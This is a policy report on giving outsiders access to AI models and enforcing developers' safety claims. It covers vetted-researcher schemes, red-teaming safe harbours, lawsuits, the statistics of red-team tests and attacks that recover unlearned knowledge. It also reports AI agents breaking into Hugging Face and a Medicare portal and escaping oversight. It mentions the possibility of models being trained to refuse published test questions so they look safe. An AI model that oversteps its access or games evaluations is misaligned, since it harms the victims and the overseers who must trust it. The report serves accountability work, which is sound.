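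The level of access would also have to depend on how dangerous that access is. NTIA cites a suggestion from GovAI, a research organisation, for a research API with tiers of access based on trust. A registered user might automatically get the public model and its output probabilities. Access to a version without filters could require a review of the project, and researchers might be allowed to work on the weights only through hosted access.

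In the genomics design, each user has a pseudonymous code that different data holders can recognise without learning the person's name, which helps them stop someone who attacks several collections at once. A similar code could help AI developers notice if one registrant asked three companies' models for different parts of a weapon. The registrar could identify the person if the evidence warranted it.

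A developer that suspected misuse could suspend an account immediately, but it would have to give the user a reason, and the registrar would hear any appeal. The registrar could then restore the account, ban the person from every participating model or report them to the police. A university team with permission to send a million requests may not be able to pay for them, so the scheme would also need a public fund or a quota of free use that developers could not reduce in response to bad results.

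### Europe's scheme for vetted researchers

The European Union already gives researchers a legal right to some secret company data. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services and places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Before the DSA, researchers who wanted internal data relied on the companies' voluntary programmes, which limited what they could study, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The regulator handles many of the researchers' applications for data because most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

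Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to get data. Researchers who need only publicly accessible data, such as public posts, apply directly to the company. Those who need internal data must persuade a national regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers" for a particular project. The project must help people understand systemic risks, such as threats to elections or the spread of illegal content, or assess the measures against them. Researchers may apply to the regulator in their own country, but the regulator in the country where the platform is based makes the final decision.

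If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which in Ireland the company has a statutory duty to meet by providing the data (*Broadcasting Act 2009*, Law Reform Commission, 2009). The company may still ask for amendments or go to court, and the two sides may enter mediation and sign agreements before any data arrive, according to the law firm Matheson's guide *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. The researcher can later lose access for breaking its terms.

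An early refusal shows how demanding the vetting is. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's attempt to study how paid political content on TikTok may have affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team was two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, and two of the three had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, and were refused on February 19, 2026, for failing five of the seven conditions summarised in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

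| What an applicant must show | Result for the TikTok study |
|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Failed |
| Independence from commercial interests | Failed |
| Disclosure of the research funding | Met |
| Adequate data security and confidentiality | Failed |
| Data and time frames that are necessary and proportionate | Failed |
| A contribution to understanding systemic risk or the measures against it | Met |
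| A commitment to publish the results free of charge | Failed, for too little explanation of what they would publish, given data protection |

The first failure was largely clerical. All three applicants worked full-time at universities, but they had sent proof in a language the Irish regulator does not accept. The other failures were more serious, because their security plans followed standards that had satisfied research funders but not the regulator. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this and conclude that an application is a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers, security officers and data protection staff from the start. Large universities can probably manage that, but a small nonprofit or a university in a poorer country would find it much harder. The scheme could then lose the variety of testers that makes outside research valuable.

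By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). At least one seems to have succeeded. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch explains that it asked for data on whether Google's AI-written search summaries keep people from visiting news sites. By September 2026 it was using vetted access for that investigation, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). AlgorithmWatch had first tried to use Article 40 in February 2024, on the day the right was supposed to begin, but the detailed rules took another 20 months.

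These results are too few to judge the scheme by, but they suggest that project-by-project vetting is poorly suited to testing AI models. The TikTok team waited nearly four months for a decision, and a developer could easily replace a model in that time. Registration by role would avoid most of the delay, because the registrar would check each person only once.

Goanta and Iamnitchi also warn that a contract for sensitive data would forbid the team to share them with anyone else. Other researchers might therefore be unable to repeat a published finding, even though the law was meant to open companies to outside scrutiny. A certifier like cascad could solve this if the contract gave it access to the data.

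The scheme will soon reach ChatGPT. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the duties might extend to the chat function as a "related system", but consider this unsettled.

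Researchers could then request OpenAI's internal data on, for example, how ChatGPT chooses news sources. They might also request a sample of usage records to check a claim about how often the product gives dangerous answers, if they could tie it to a systemic risk of the search service. But Article 40 gives a right to data, and repeating a dangerous capability test requires running the model. The article therefore seems a weak legal basis for demanding a version without filters, let alone the weights.

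The AI Act provides for access to a model's weights, but it gives outside academics no right of their own to that access. They can take part in evaluations only if the Commission appoints them. Otherwise, an academic who doubts a developer's claim can only test the public product, as any customer can, or try to persuade officials to investigate.

### Safe harbours for testers

Researchers who test the public product also take risks. Longpre and colleagues found that in 2024 the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited independent tests for most sensitive flaws. A researcher who got a model to produce hate speech to document the problem broke the same rules as someone who did it for propaganda. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Losing an account can end other projects that depend on the same model.

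Longpre and colleagues propose two protections for researchers. A legal safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue people for good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts from suspension. The technical one is harder to provide because a company's automated monitors cannot distinguish researchers from attackers by their prompts. The company could exempt accounts that a trusted university has authorised in advance, or keep its normal enforcement and offer suspended researchers a proper appeal.

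Supporters of these protections point to computer security, where researchers have long faced lawsuits for finding flaws. In 2022 the US Department of Justice advised prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That guidance covers only criminal charges, so a company can still sue a researcher or close their account.

The evidence that fear deters AI researchers is weaker than the evidence that outsiders find flaws. It comes mainly from informal discussions among the 23 co-authors and their colleagues, many of whom would benefit from the change. They describe people who picked safer topics, such as harmless text prompts, or waited to see whether a company would punish someone else. These accounts are plausible, but it is hard to count studies that were never begun.

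Developers have adopted parts of the idea, usually through bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. OpenAI launched one in 2023 and promised legal protection to good-faith security researchers, but excluded jailbreaks. In 2024 Anthropic offered to pay for jailbreaks that work across many topics, but at first only to testers it had invited. Such an invitation protects the invited person, but the company still decides who can test its models. A full safe harbour would protect anyone who followed published rules, whether or not the company would have invited them.

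Even a complete safe harbour would not give researchers more access. It would protect those who test the public product, but they still could not see the filters, the weights or the records.

### Misuse, leaked questions and dangerous findings

Developers' most serious objection is that a registrant might misuse the model. An employer can confirm that someone is a biologist but cannot vouch for their intentions, and someone could steal an honest researcher's account. The objection is weaker if registrants get the same model as the public with higher usage limits, because a criminal would gain little by joining and would have to provide a verified name. It is stronger if they get a version without filters, which a single bad registrant could use to do great harm.

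The sanctions from genomics are poorly suited to that second case. A university can discipline a scientist who identified a patient, and the threat probably deters most people with a career to lose, but it would not deter someone who meant to release a pathogen. For the most dangerous abilities, supporters of open testing should accept a much smaller group of testers. A government institute or a certifier would run the tests, and a second such body would repeat them. Independent researchers could still examine the method.

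Another problem is that publishing test questions can make the test less reliable over time. Once the questions are on the web, a developer's next model may learn the answers during training, even if nobody intended it, and a high score is then weak evidence of ability. A company that wanted to look safe could also train its model to refuse exactly those questions.

Researchers can publish a sample of the questions and leave the rest with a certifier that runs them on request. Before the test, they can also publish a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the question file and that changes if anyone alters the file. When they retire and release the questions, readers can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody swapped the hard ones for easy ones afterwards. But outsiders cannot examine the hidden questions while the result is still news, so the certifier has to let a few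 independent reviewers read them.

Publishing findings can also be dangerous, since readers can use a paper that explains how to bypass a model's safeguards to do so themselves. Security researchers usually tell the company first and publish after a fixed delay, which gives it time to fix the flaw. AI research had no settled custom of this kind in 2024. According to Longpre and colleagues, some cautious researchers shared findings only with close contacts, which made the work harder to reproduce and kept the public uninformed.

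A fixed deadline is important because a developer with a veto could delay an embarrassing paper forever. But some jailbreaks have no quick fix, and the same one may work on several companies' models, so the researcher may need to warn them all. Registration would let researchers publish in two parts. The public paper would state which safeguard failed, how often and in which model version, while registered researchers could read the working prompts and repeat the attack.

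## Whether self-reports can be enforced when only the developer holds the evidence

Researchers who doubt a developer's safety report can publish their doubts, but a government that wants to punish the developer must learn that something may be wrong, obtain proof, show that a statement was false or that the developer broke its own framework, and then impose a penalty large enough to matter. The developer influences nearly all of these steps because it monitors its own incidents, keeps the logs and writes the framework the government will judge it by.

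### From a breach to a penalty

To penalize a developer for a breach, an authority has to learn about the breach, get proof, and win the case, so the chances of success at each step multiply. If the authority has an even chance at each step, the developer faces a one in eight chance of a penalty, and a $1 million penalty costs it an average of only $125,000 per breach.

A company that cared only about money would obey the rule if p × F > G, where p is the chance of being penalised, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains from the breach. If proper tests would delay a release and cost $10 million, a single penalty at SB 53's $1 million maximum would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. A $300 million fine would deter it if the chance of a penalty were above about 3.3%. But if the only evidence is in the company's files and the chance of a penalty is one in a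 thousand, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion.

Real companies also worry about their reputation, and many of their staff care about safety. Going by the arithmetic, though, heavier penalties can make up for a fairly low chance of being caught, but not for a tiny one.

### Learning that something happened

Sometimes even the developer doesn't know what its agents have done. OpenAI took about a week to find out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and found evidence on July 20 that OpenAI agents were responsible. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

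SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can report an incident later than one that monitors them well. A larger fine for late reports would not fix this, and might discourage companies from looking for incidents.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A delay like this can come from slow detection, slow notification or both. A heavy penalty would work well against a company that knew about a breach and kept quiet, but an authority would need the company's own records to establish when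 it knew.

Outsiders can find a breach if it leaves traces in public. A September letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) says researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had written nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about this by June and had taken steps to cut off access. They could not have found a breach that stayed inside the company's network.

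### When companies decide whether a law applies to them

New York City has tried since July 2023 to enforce Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for race and gender bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested compliance in *Null Compliance* by having 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. The investigators found audits from only 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

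The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does, so these figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might be breaking the law, might use no such tool, or might have decided that its tool did not count. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell which explanation is right.

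Nearly all the published audits also reported impact ratios above 0.8, meaning that the tool selected each group at least four-fifths as often as the group it favoured most. That threshold is a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that saw a bad result could also have decided that the law did not apply and published nothing. AI developers have similar discretion when they judge whether a model has reached a danger threshold in their own frameworks.

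The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department had received just two complaints in two years, and three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about such tools went to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Enforcement was therefore weak partly because the city lacked effort and skill, and neither larger fines nor a new right of access would have fixed that.

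The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 raise the same problem, though they impose no legal duty. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

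A zero could mean that a company protected its weights badly, or that it protected them well but did not say so. A company could also score well by publishing an impressive account of protections it did not have. The scores are therefore good evidence about openness but much weaker evidence about security. Checking security would require inside access to the company.

### The complaints under SB 53

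In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early public allegation under SB 53 about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had placed the model in its "high risk" category for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards for such models against behaviour like deception and sabotage of safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

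OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human help. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify this in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

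The dispute was mainly about the meaning of the framework, which was public. Neither a larger fine nor access to the model would make the framework's wording clearer. However, if OpenAI's reading is right, someone still has to establish how autonomous the model was, which requires test results or the model itself. A company that writes its own rules has reason to word them loosely, so legislators could let a regulator reject a commitment too vague to check.

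The Midas Project's second allegation is much easier to assess, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group said in September that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models. If the framework clearly promises these assessments by a certain date, enforcing the promise requires only a penalty.

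Neither allegation concerned the Hugging Face break-in, which SB 53 did not cover, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

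### California's suit against OpenAI

State attorneys general turned to older laws. A coalition of 15 states, led by the Iowa Attorney General's Office, wrote to OpenAI to demand an explanation of the break-in. Iowa's office complained that the company's public statements had been vague, but a company can answer a letter vaguely too. At the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which carries a legal duty to respond, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

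California Attorney General Bonta sued about seven weeks later. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but in the weeks before the attack ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state wants penalties as well as court orders that would change how OpenAI behaves, and the orders might matter more to the company than a fine.

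The suit shows that a state can sue over a misleading safety claim without a special right to inspect models. But by the time the state sued, the attack was public and a victim had published its own evidence. The state pleads its facts "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for allegations that a party believes but has not yet proved. It will need OpenAI's monitoring records and internal messages to prove them. A subpoena can reach documents like these, but it is poorly suited to discovering a problem that a company has not disclosed.

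### How proof is withheld in court

Private claimants have an even harder time. In US lawsuits, each side can demand evidence from the other through a procedure called discovery, but must show that the evidence is relevant and worth the cost of producing it. Cen, Ismael and Zheng call this a "Catch-22" in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*. Claimants must show why they need the evidence before the company has to hand any over, but they cannot show this without first seeing some of it.

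Two courts reached opposite decisions on whether a criminal defendant could see the source code of TrueAllele, a program that helps judge whether a DNA sample came from a particular person. In *Chubbs*, a 2015 California case, the court refused access, partly because published descriptions of the method and existing validation studies seemed sufficient. In *Pickett*, a 2021 New Jersey case, the court granted it. The court observed that the developer had written six of the seven validation studies himself and that the seventh acknowledged his involvement.

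The defence in *Pickett* could also cite an audit of a similar program's code, which found that the program left out certain data. Nobody could have seen this omission from the published method, and it later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. So the defendant could show why code mattered only because someone had already obtained another program's code. A claimant against an AI developer may have no such example, and the developer's own safety tests resemble the studies that the New Jersey court distrusted.

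Even claimants who win access can struggle to use it. When The New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI over copyright, the company set up two virtual machines where their lawyers could search its training data. The Times said its side had spent more than 150 hours searching when the programs and search results on one machine were deleted. The newspapers blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the machine. The newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny nearly 500 million statements, which the company called unreasonable. The court eventually decided that OpenAI would search for the newspapers' web addresses and six-word sequences from their articles. This method is workable but can miss paraphrases and short quotations.

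Cen and colleagues list seven things that a developer usually has and a claimant lacks: the model, data, documents, usage logs, expertise, computing power and software infrastructure. One can often make up for the lack of another. For example, good documentation and enough computing power might compensate for limited access to the model. A company worried about disclosing its source code could therefore offer supervised tests instead, and a court could ask whether those tests would be enough to prove the claim.

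They also propose a three-step test for judges. First, the judge asks whether the claimant can already prove the case, and whether the claimant could prove it with everything the company has. Access is justified only if the first answer is no and the second is yes. Next, the judge compares two ratios:

benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access ÷ risk of minimum access

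The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access independently. The risk is the company's expected loss from granting access. The minimum is the least access needed to reproduce the events behind the claim. If the request passes, the company may still propose an alternative that serves the same purpose and does not lower the ratio of benefit to risk.

The test is useful because it stops a company from defeating a request just by claiming a trade secret, but the ratio can favour excessive requests. For example, a sample of logs might be enough to prove a claim. Reproducing the sample would cost the claimant $2 million, and disclosing it would expose the company to an expected loss of $100,000, for a ratio of 20. But the claimant asks for the weights instead. Training an equivalent model would cost $500 million, and a 1% chance of a leak costing $1 billion is an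 expected loss of $10 million, so the ratio is 50. The weights pass the test, and the company cannot offer the logs instead because that would lower the ratio. Cen and colleagues reply that risk may also grow with access, but here it grows more slowly than the benefit. A judge would need a separate rule against asking for more than the claim requires.

Their cases are illustrations and do not show how often claims fail for lack of evidence. They also discuss the "adverse inference", a remedy that requires no access, under which a court may assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. This can penalize secrecy, but only after someone has brought a case.

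### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Developers could avoid many of these disputes by giving outsiders access voluntarily, and METR has tested how well that works. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies used those models internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the Frontier Risk Report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risks so far.

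METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start operating on a small scale without permission, but that the agents could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation or protected it from a determined effort to shut it down. It expected the danger to grow substantially within months. Public evidence alone could not have supported these conclusions, because they concern models and practices that customers never see. METR also assessed each company over a period of time, which covers internal use better than a test just before a product's release.

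METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. This protects METR's conclusions better than giving the companies a general right to edit would. Readers still cannot see the evidence that a company withheld, so they must trust METR that it would not have changed its conclusions.

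The weak point is that the companies could have refused. xAI, which later signed the White House accord, was not among the four companies. The findings also did not oblige anyone to act. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months after the report appeared.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of that break-in shows in more detail how voluntary access works. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, first visited OpenAI for two days at the end of July. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they told OpenAI that the data had gaps, and the company invited them back twice in August to examine more.

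The day before it agreed the terms, METR published a list of what investigators of such incidents should have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list. OpenAI supplied only part of what METR listed.

| What METR wanted for such investigations | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too |
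| Complete records of the agents' work | About 1,300 transcripts, with a bit over 90% of the relevant message-board activity by METR's estimate |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the role of training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records dated from July 7 or later. Related activity had begun in May and continued after July 13. Six of the seven questions resembled ones that METR had proposed before, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators could not assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how far the security breach extended, how well the safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI's own investigation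 and planned fixes were adequate. A regulator would probably have started with these topics. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

OpenAI did supply a lot of evidence, including transcripts that it said were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign otherwise. To test whether the set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The test was clever, but both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI, and some of the records were unreliable.

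OpenAI could redact non-public information, but not a general description of the scope and terms. The company let METR publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company had more than 100. As a safeguard, METR stated at the front that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers therefore know whether to worry about what is missing, and OpenAI would have been embarrassed if METR had refused to make the statement.

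METR is funded by donations and took no payment from OpenAI apart from the free API credits. But the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. METR says this worry affected judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

The greatest practical obstacle was the volume of transcripts, which Semafor compares to about 10,000 novels. To read them all in six days, each of the three people would have had to read the equivalent of more than 500 novels a day, so they relied heavily on AI agents. Greenblatt called the result a "slop-vestigation" and wrote afterwards that nobody has good methods for understanding what large groups of AI agents do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told The Next Web that the field was using "unproven and currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate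 human time".

A later test supports them. *How good are slop-vestigators?* measured how well AI models could investigate a similar incident, and the best covered at most 51% of the known findings. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from inside an AI company, even when the data pointed to Anthropic, so bias toward their own developer does not seem to explain the difference. Investigators would still be wise to use models from several companies.

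METR, which took part in the investigation, praised OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and called the exercise an excellent precedent. A press report that OpenAI had dictated the terms alarmed Senator Blumenthal, who asked the company whether it had refused any of the investigators' requests. He wants independent audits to be compulsory. Both assessments are reasonable, because the public learned much more than it would have from OpenAI alone, but OpenAI decided which questions the investigators could answer.

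### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators also depend on employees who will speak to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

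The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Either account could be true, or both could be partly true. A company can have good reasons to restrict what its staff tell an outside group, even one it works with, but it can also use a confidentiality rule to punish people it finds inconvenient. OpenAI holds most of the messages that would help settle the question.

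Whatever the truth, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. SB 53's whistleblower protections might not help them, because the law does not cover reports to an outside evaluator. An audit agreement could protect them by stating what staff may discuss and forbidding the company to punish them for discussing it.

### What heavier penalties could cure

Heavier penalties would help most where the duty is clear and outsiders can see the breach. A large enough fine could change a company's decision to withhold a risk assessment it promised to publish, to ignore a subpoena, or not to warn the victim of a break-in it knew about.

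Penalties do little about problems the company has not noticed, such as a flawed test that everyone trusts or an intrusion its monitors missed. To find these, someone outside the company has to examine the tests and logs. Vague commitments need clearer drafting, and an authority that rarely checks needs more staff.

Raising the penalty can also backfire. If a company will be fined heavily for an incident even when it reports it, a larger fine gives it more reason to stay silent. Legislators can reduce this problem by making the penalty much larger for concealed incidents than for those reported promptly, but this deters concealment only if some concealed incidents are discovered.

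A legal right to see a developer's records would make false safety claims easier to deter. Suppose a developer saves $10 million by skipping tests and making a false claim. If its chance of being caught is one in a thousand, the fine must exceed $10 billion to outweigh the saving, and few governments would impose such a fine and few courts would uphold it. If an authority with access to the records examined a random tenth of the developer's safety claims each year and could recognise a false one, the chance would be about 10%, and a fine of just over $100 million would be enough.

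## How much access each kind of claim requires

Random inspections deter false safety claims only if inspectors can recognise a false claim. Inspectors can check some claims with only the public product and plenty of time, but they may be unable to check others even with a full copy of the weights.

### Three million requests

Consider again the developer that says its deployed model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in a million requests. An outsider settles what counts as dangerous help, sends the model n requests and gets no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is p and each request is an independent test, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean result very unlikely, so the outsider can rule high rates out. By convention, the outsider rules out any rate at which a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. The boundary is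 the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, the outsider can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Bringing 3/n down to one in a million takes about three million tests. At 10,000 requests a day, that takes 300 days, and the developer may well replace the model before the outsider finishes. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the test takes 460 days.

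A developer whose claim is accurate could easily fail this test. If the true rate is just under one in a million, three million requests will produce at least one dangerous answer about 95% of the time. If the rate is one in ten million, the model has roughly a three in four chance of passing. The outsider could allow one failure, but would then need about 4.7 million requests to support the same claim.

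Exposing a badly false claim takes far less testing. If the true rate is one in a thousand, 3,000 requests have about a 95% chance of producing a dangerous answer. If the claim were true, that chance would be only 0.3%, so a single dangerous answer is strong evidence against the developer. The amount of testing needed therefore depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a statistical test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the law presumes that the developer is right, an auditor can expose a gross exaggeration with a few thousand requests, but would probably miss a claim that is wrong by a factor of two. If the developer has to prove its claim, someone has to pay for millions of requests.

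Standard test sets are too small to rule out rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight widely used ones, and the largest had 2,100 prompts. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, shows only that the failure rate is probably below one in 174. A model that failed once in a thousand requests would still get a clean result 59% of the time. But 299 clean answers are enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred, so Kaur does not dismiss such tests as worthless. Even very large tests sometimes find no failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), nine combinations of a model and a question template produced no failures in 100,000 tests each. By the rule of three, their failure rates could still be as high as one in 33,000.

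### Why deliberate misuse breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. Testers often write prompts in families of variations on one idea, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Kaur gives a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the outsider would need about 5.7 million requests instead of three million.

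What the tester counts also matters. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, but the card does not state how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful answer, but not the share of answers that are harmful, which is closer to what a user experiences.

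The rule also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the harmful prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. A model that never fails on one kind of request could still fail at any rate on another. For a claim about ordinary traffic, the outsider can solve this problem by drawing test requests at random from the developer's usage logs.

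Testing a model on random requests doesn't show how well it resists deliberate misuse, because attackers don't choose prompts at random. If one prompt in a billion gets past the safeguards, three million random requests would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who found it could use it every day and post it online. Resistance to misuse depends on how much skill and effort an attacker needs to find a working prompt, which a failure rate doesn't measure.

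Attackers can also try again after failing. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests that divide a dangerous task into steps and try an AI agent a few times on each. Suppose the task has k steps, the agent has a small chance p of completing a step on each attempt, and the attacker can make B single-step attempts in total. If the agent must start over after every failure, its chance of finishing is roughly Bpᵏ. If it keeps its progress, the chance is roughly (Bp)ᵏ/k!. With four steps, a one in a thousand chance at each and 100 attempts, the agent's chance of finishing is about one in ten billion if it must start over and one in 240,000 if it keeps its progress.

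The same test record can therefore support very different claims. If an agent fails ten times out of ten at each of four steps, the tester can be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing the task is at most 1%. This limit holds for up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only ten if they erase none. It also assumes that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than in the test, which the test cannot establish. An attacker with better tools or more patience than the testers could make the agent more likely to succeed.

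Skilled testers who adapt their attacks are much more informative than a fixed list of prompts, provided they can tell safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur imagines a campaign that would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. For a harm that occurs once in a thousand requests, one such campaign failing to break a model is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers on a fixed list. If the campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, its failure is very little evidence. To learn these percentages, testers need to try their methods on a model known to have the weakness. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often the tests succeed on them. An outsider would usually have to ask the developer for such a model.

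### The argument for deeper access in 2024

Developers have long preferred outside testing. Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues argued the opposite in January 2024, when outside audits of leading closed models were still mostly black-box. They pointed out that a finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists, but not that none does.

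One example is an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the model's answers to users who present themselves as conservative or liberal, and might choose questions that don't reveal the pandering. White-box access lets the auditor check whether the model's internal states contain any trace of the user's politics. If no classifier could find one, the model would have nothing to base its pandering on.

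Casper and colleagues also noted that several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from white-box methods. Researchers had used the gradients of open-weight models to find harmful prompts and then tried them on the closed models. Attackers can do this too, so an auditor limited to hand-written prompts might have weaker tools than they do.

This argument about what the methods made possible was based on a survey of earlier research. Researchers have since experimented by hiding something in a model and measuring who can find it.

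### Fine-tuning brings out hidden skills

The best evidence for deeper access concerns claims that a model lacks a dangerous skill. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied 65 versions of a small open-weight model, Llama 3 8B, each trained to forget biology that could help someone make a weapon. They tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt-based attack and six kinds of tampering, which change the model's weights or internal states. The scores below are the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of that biology.

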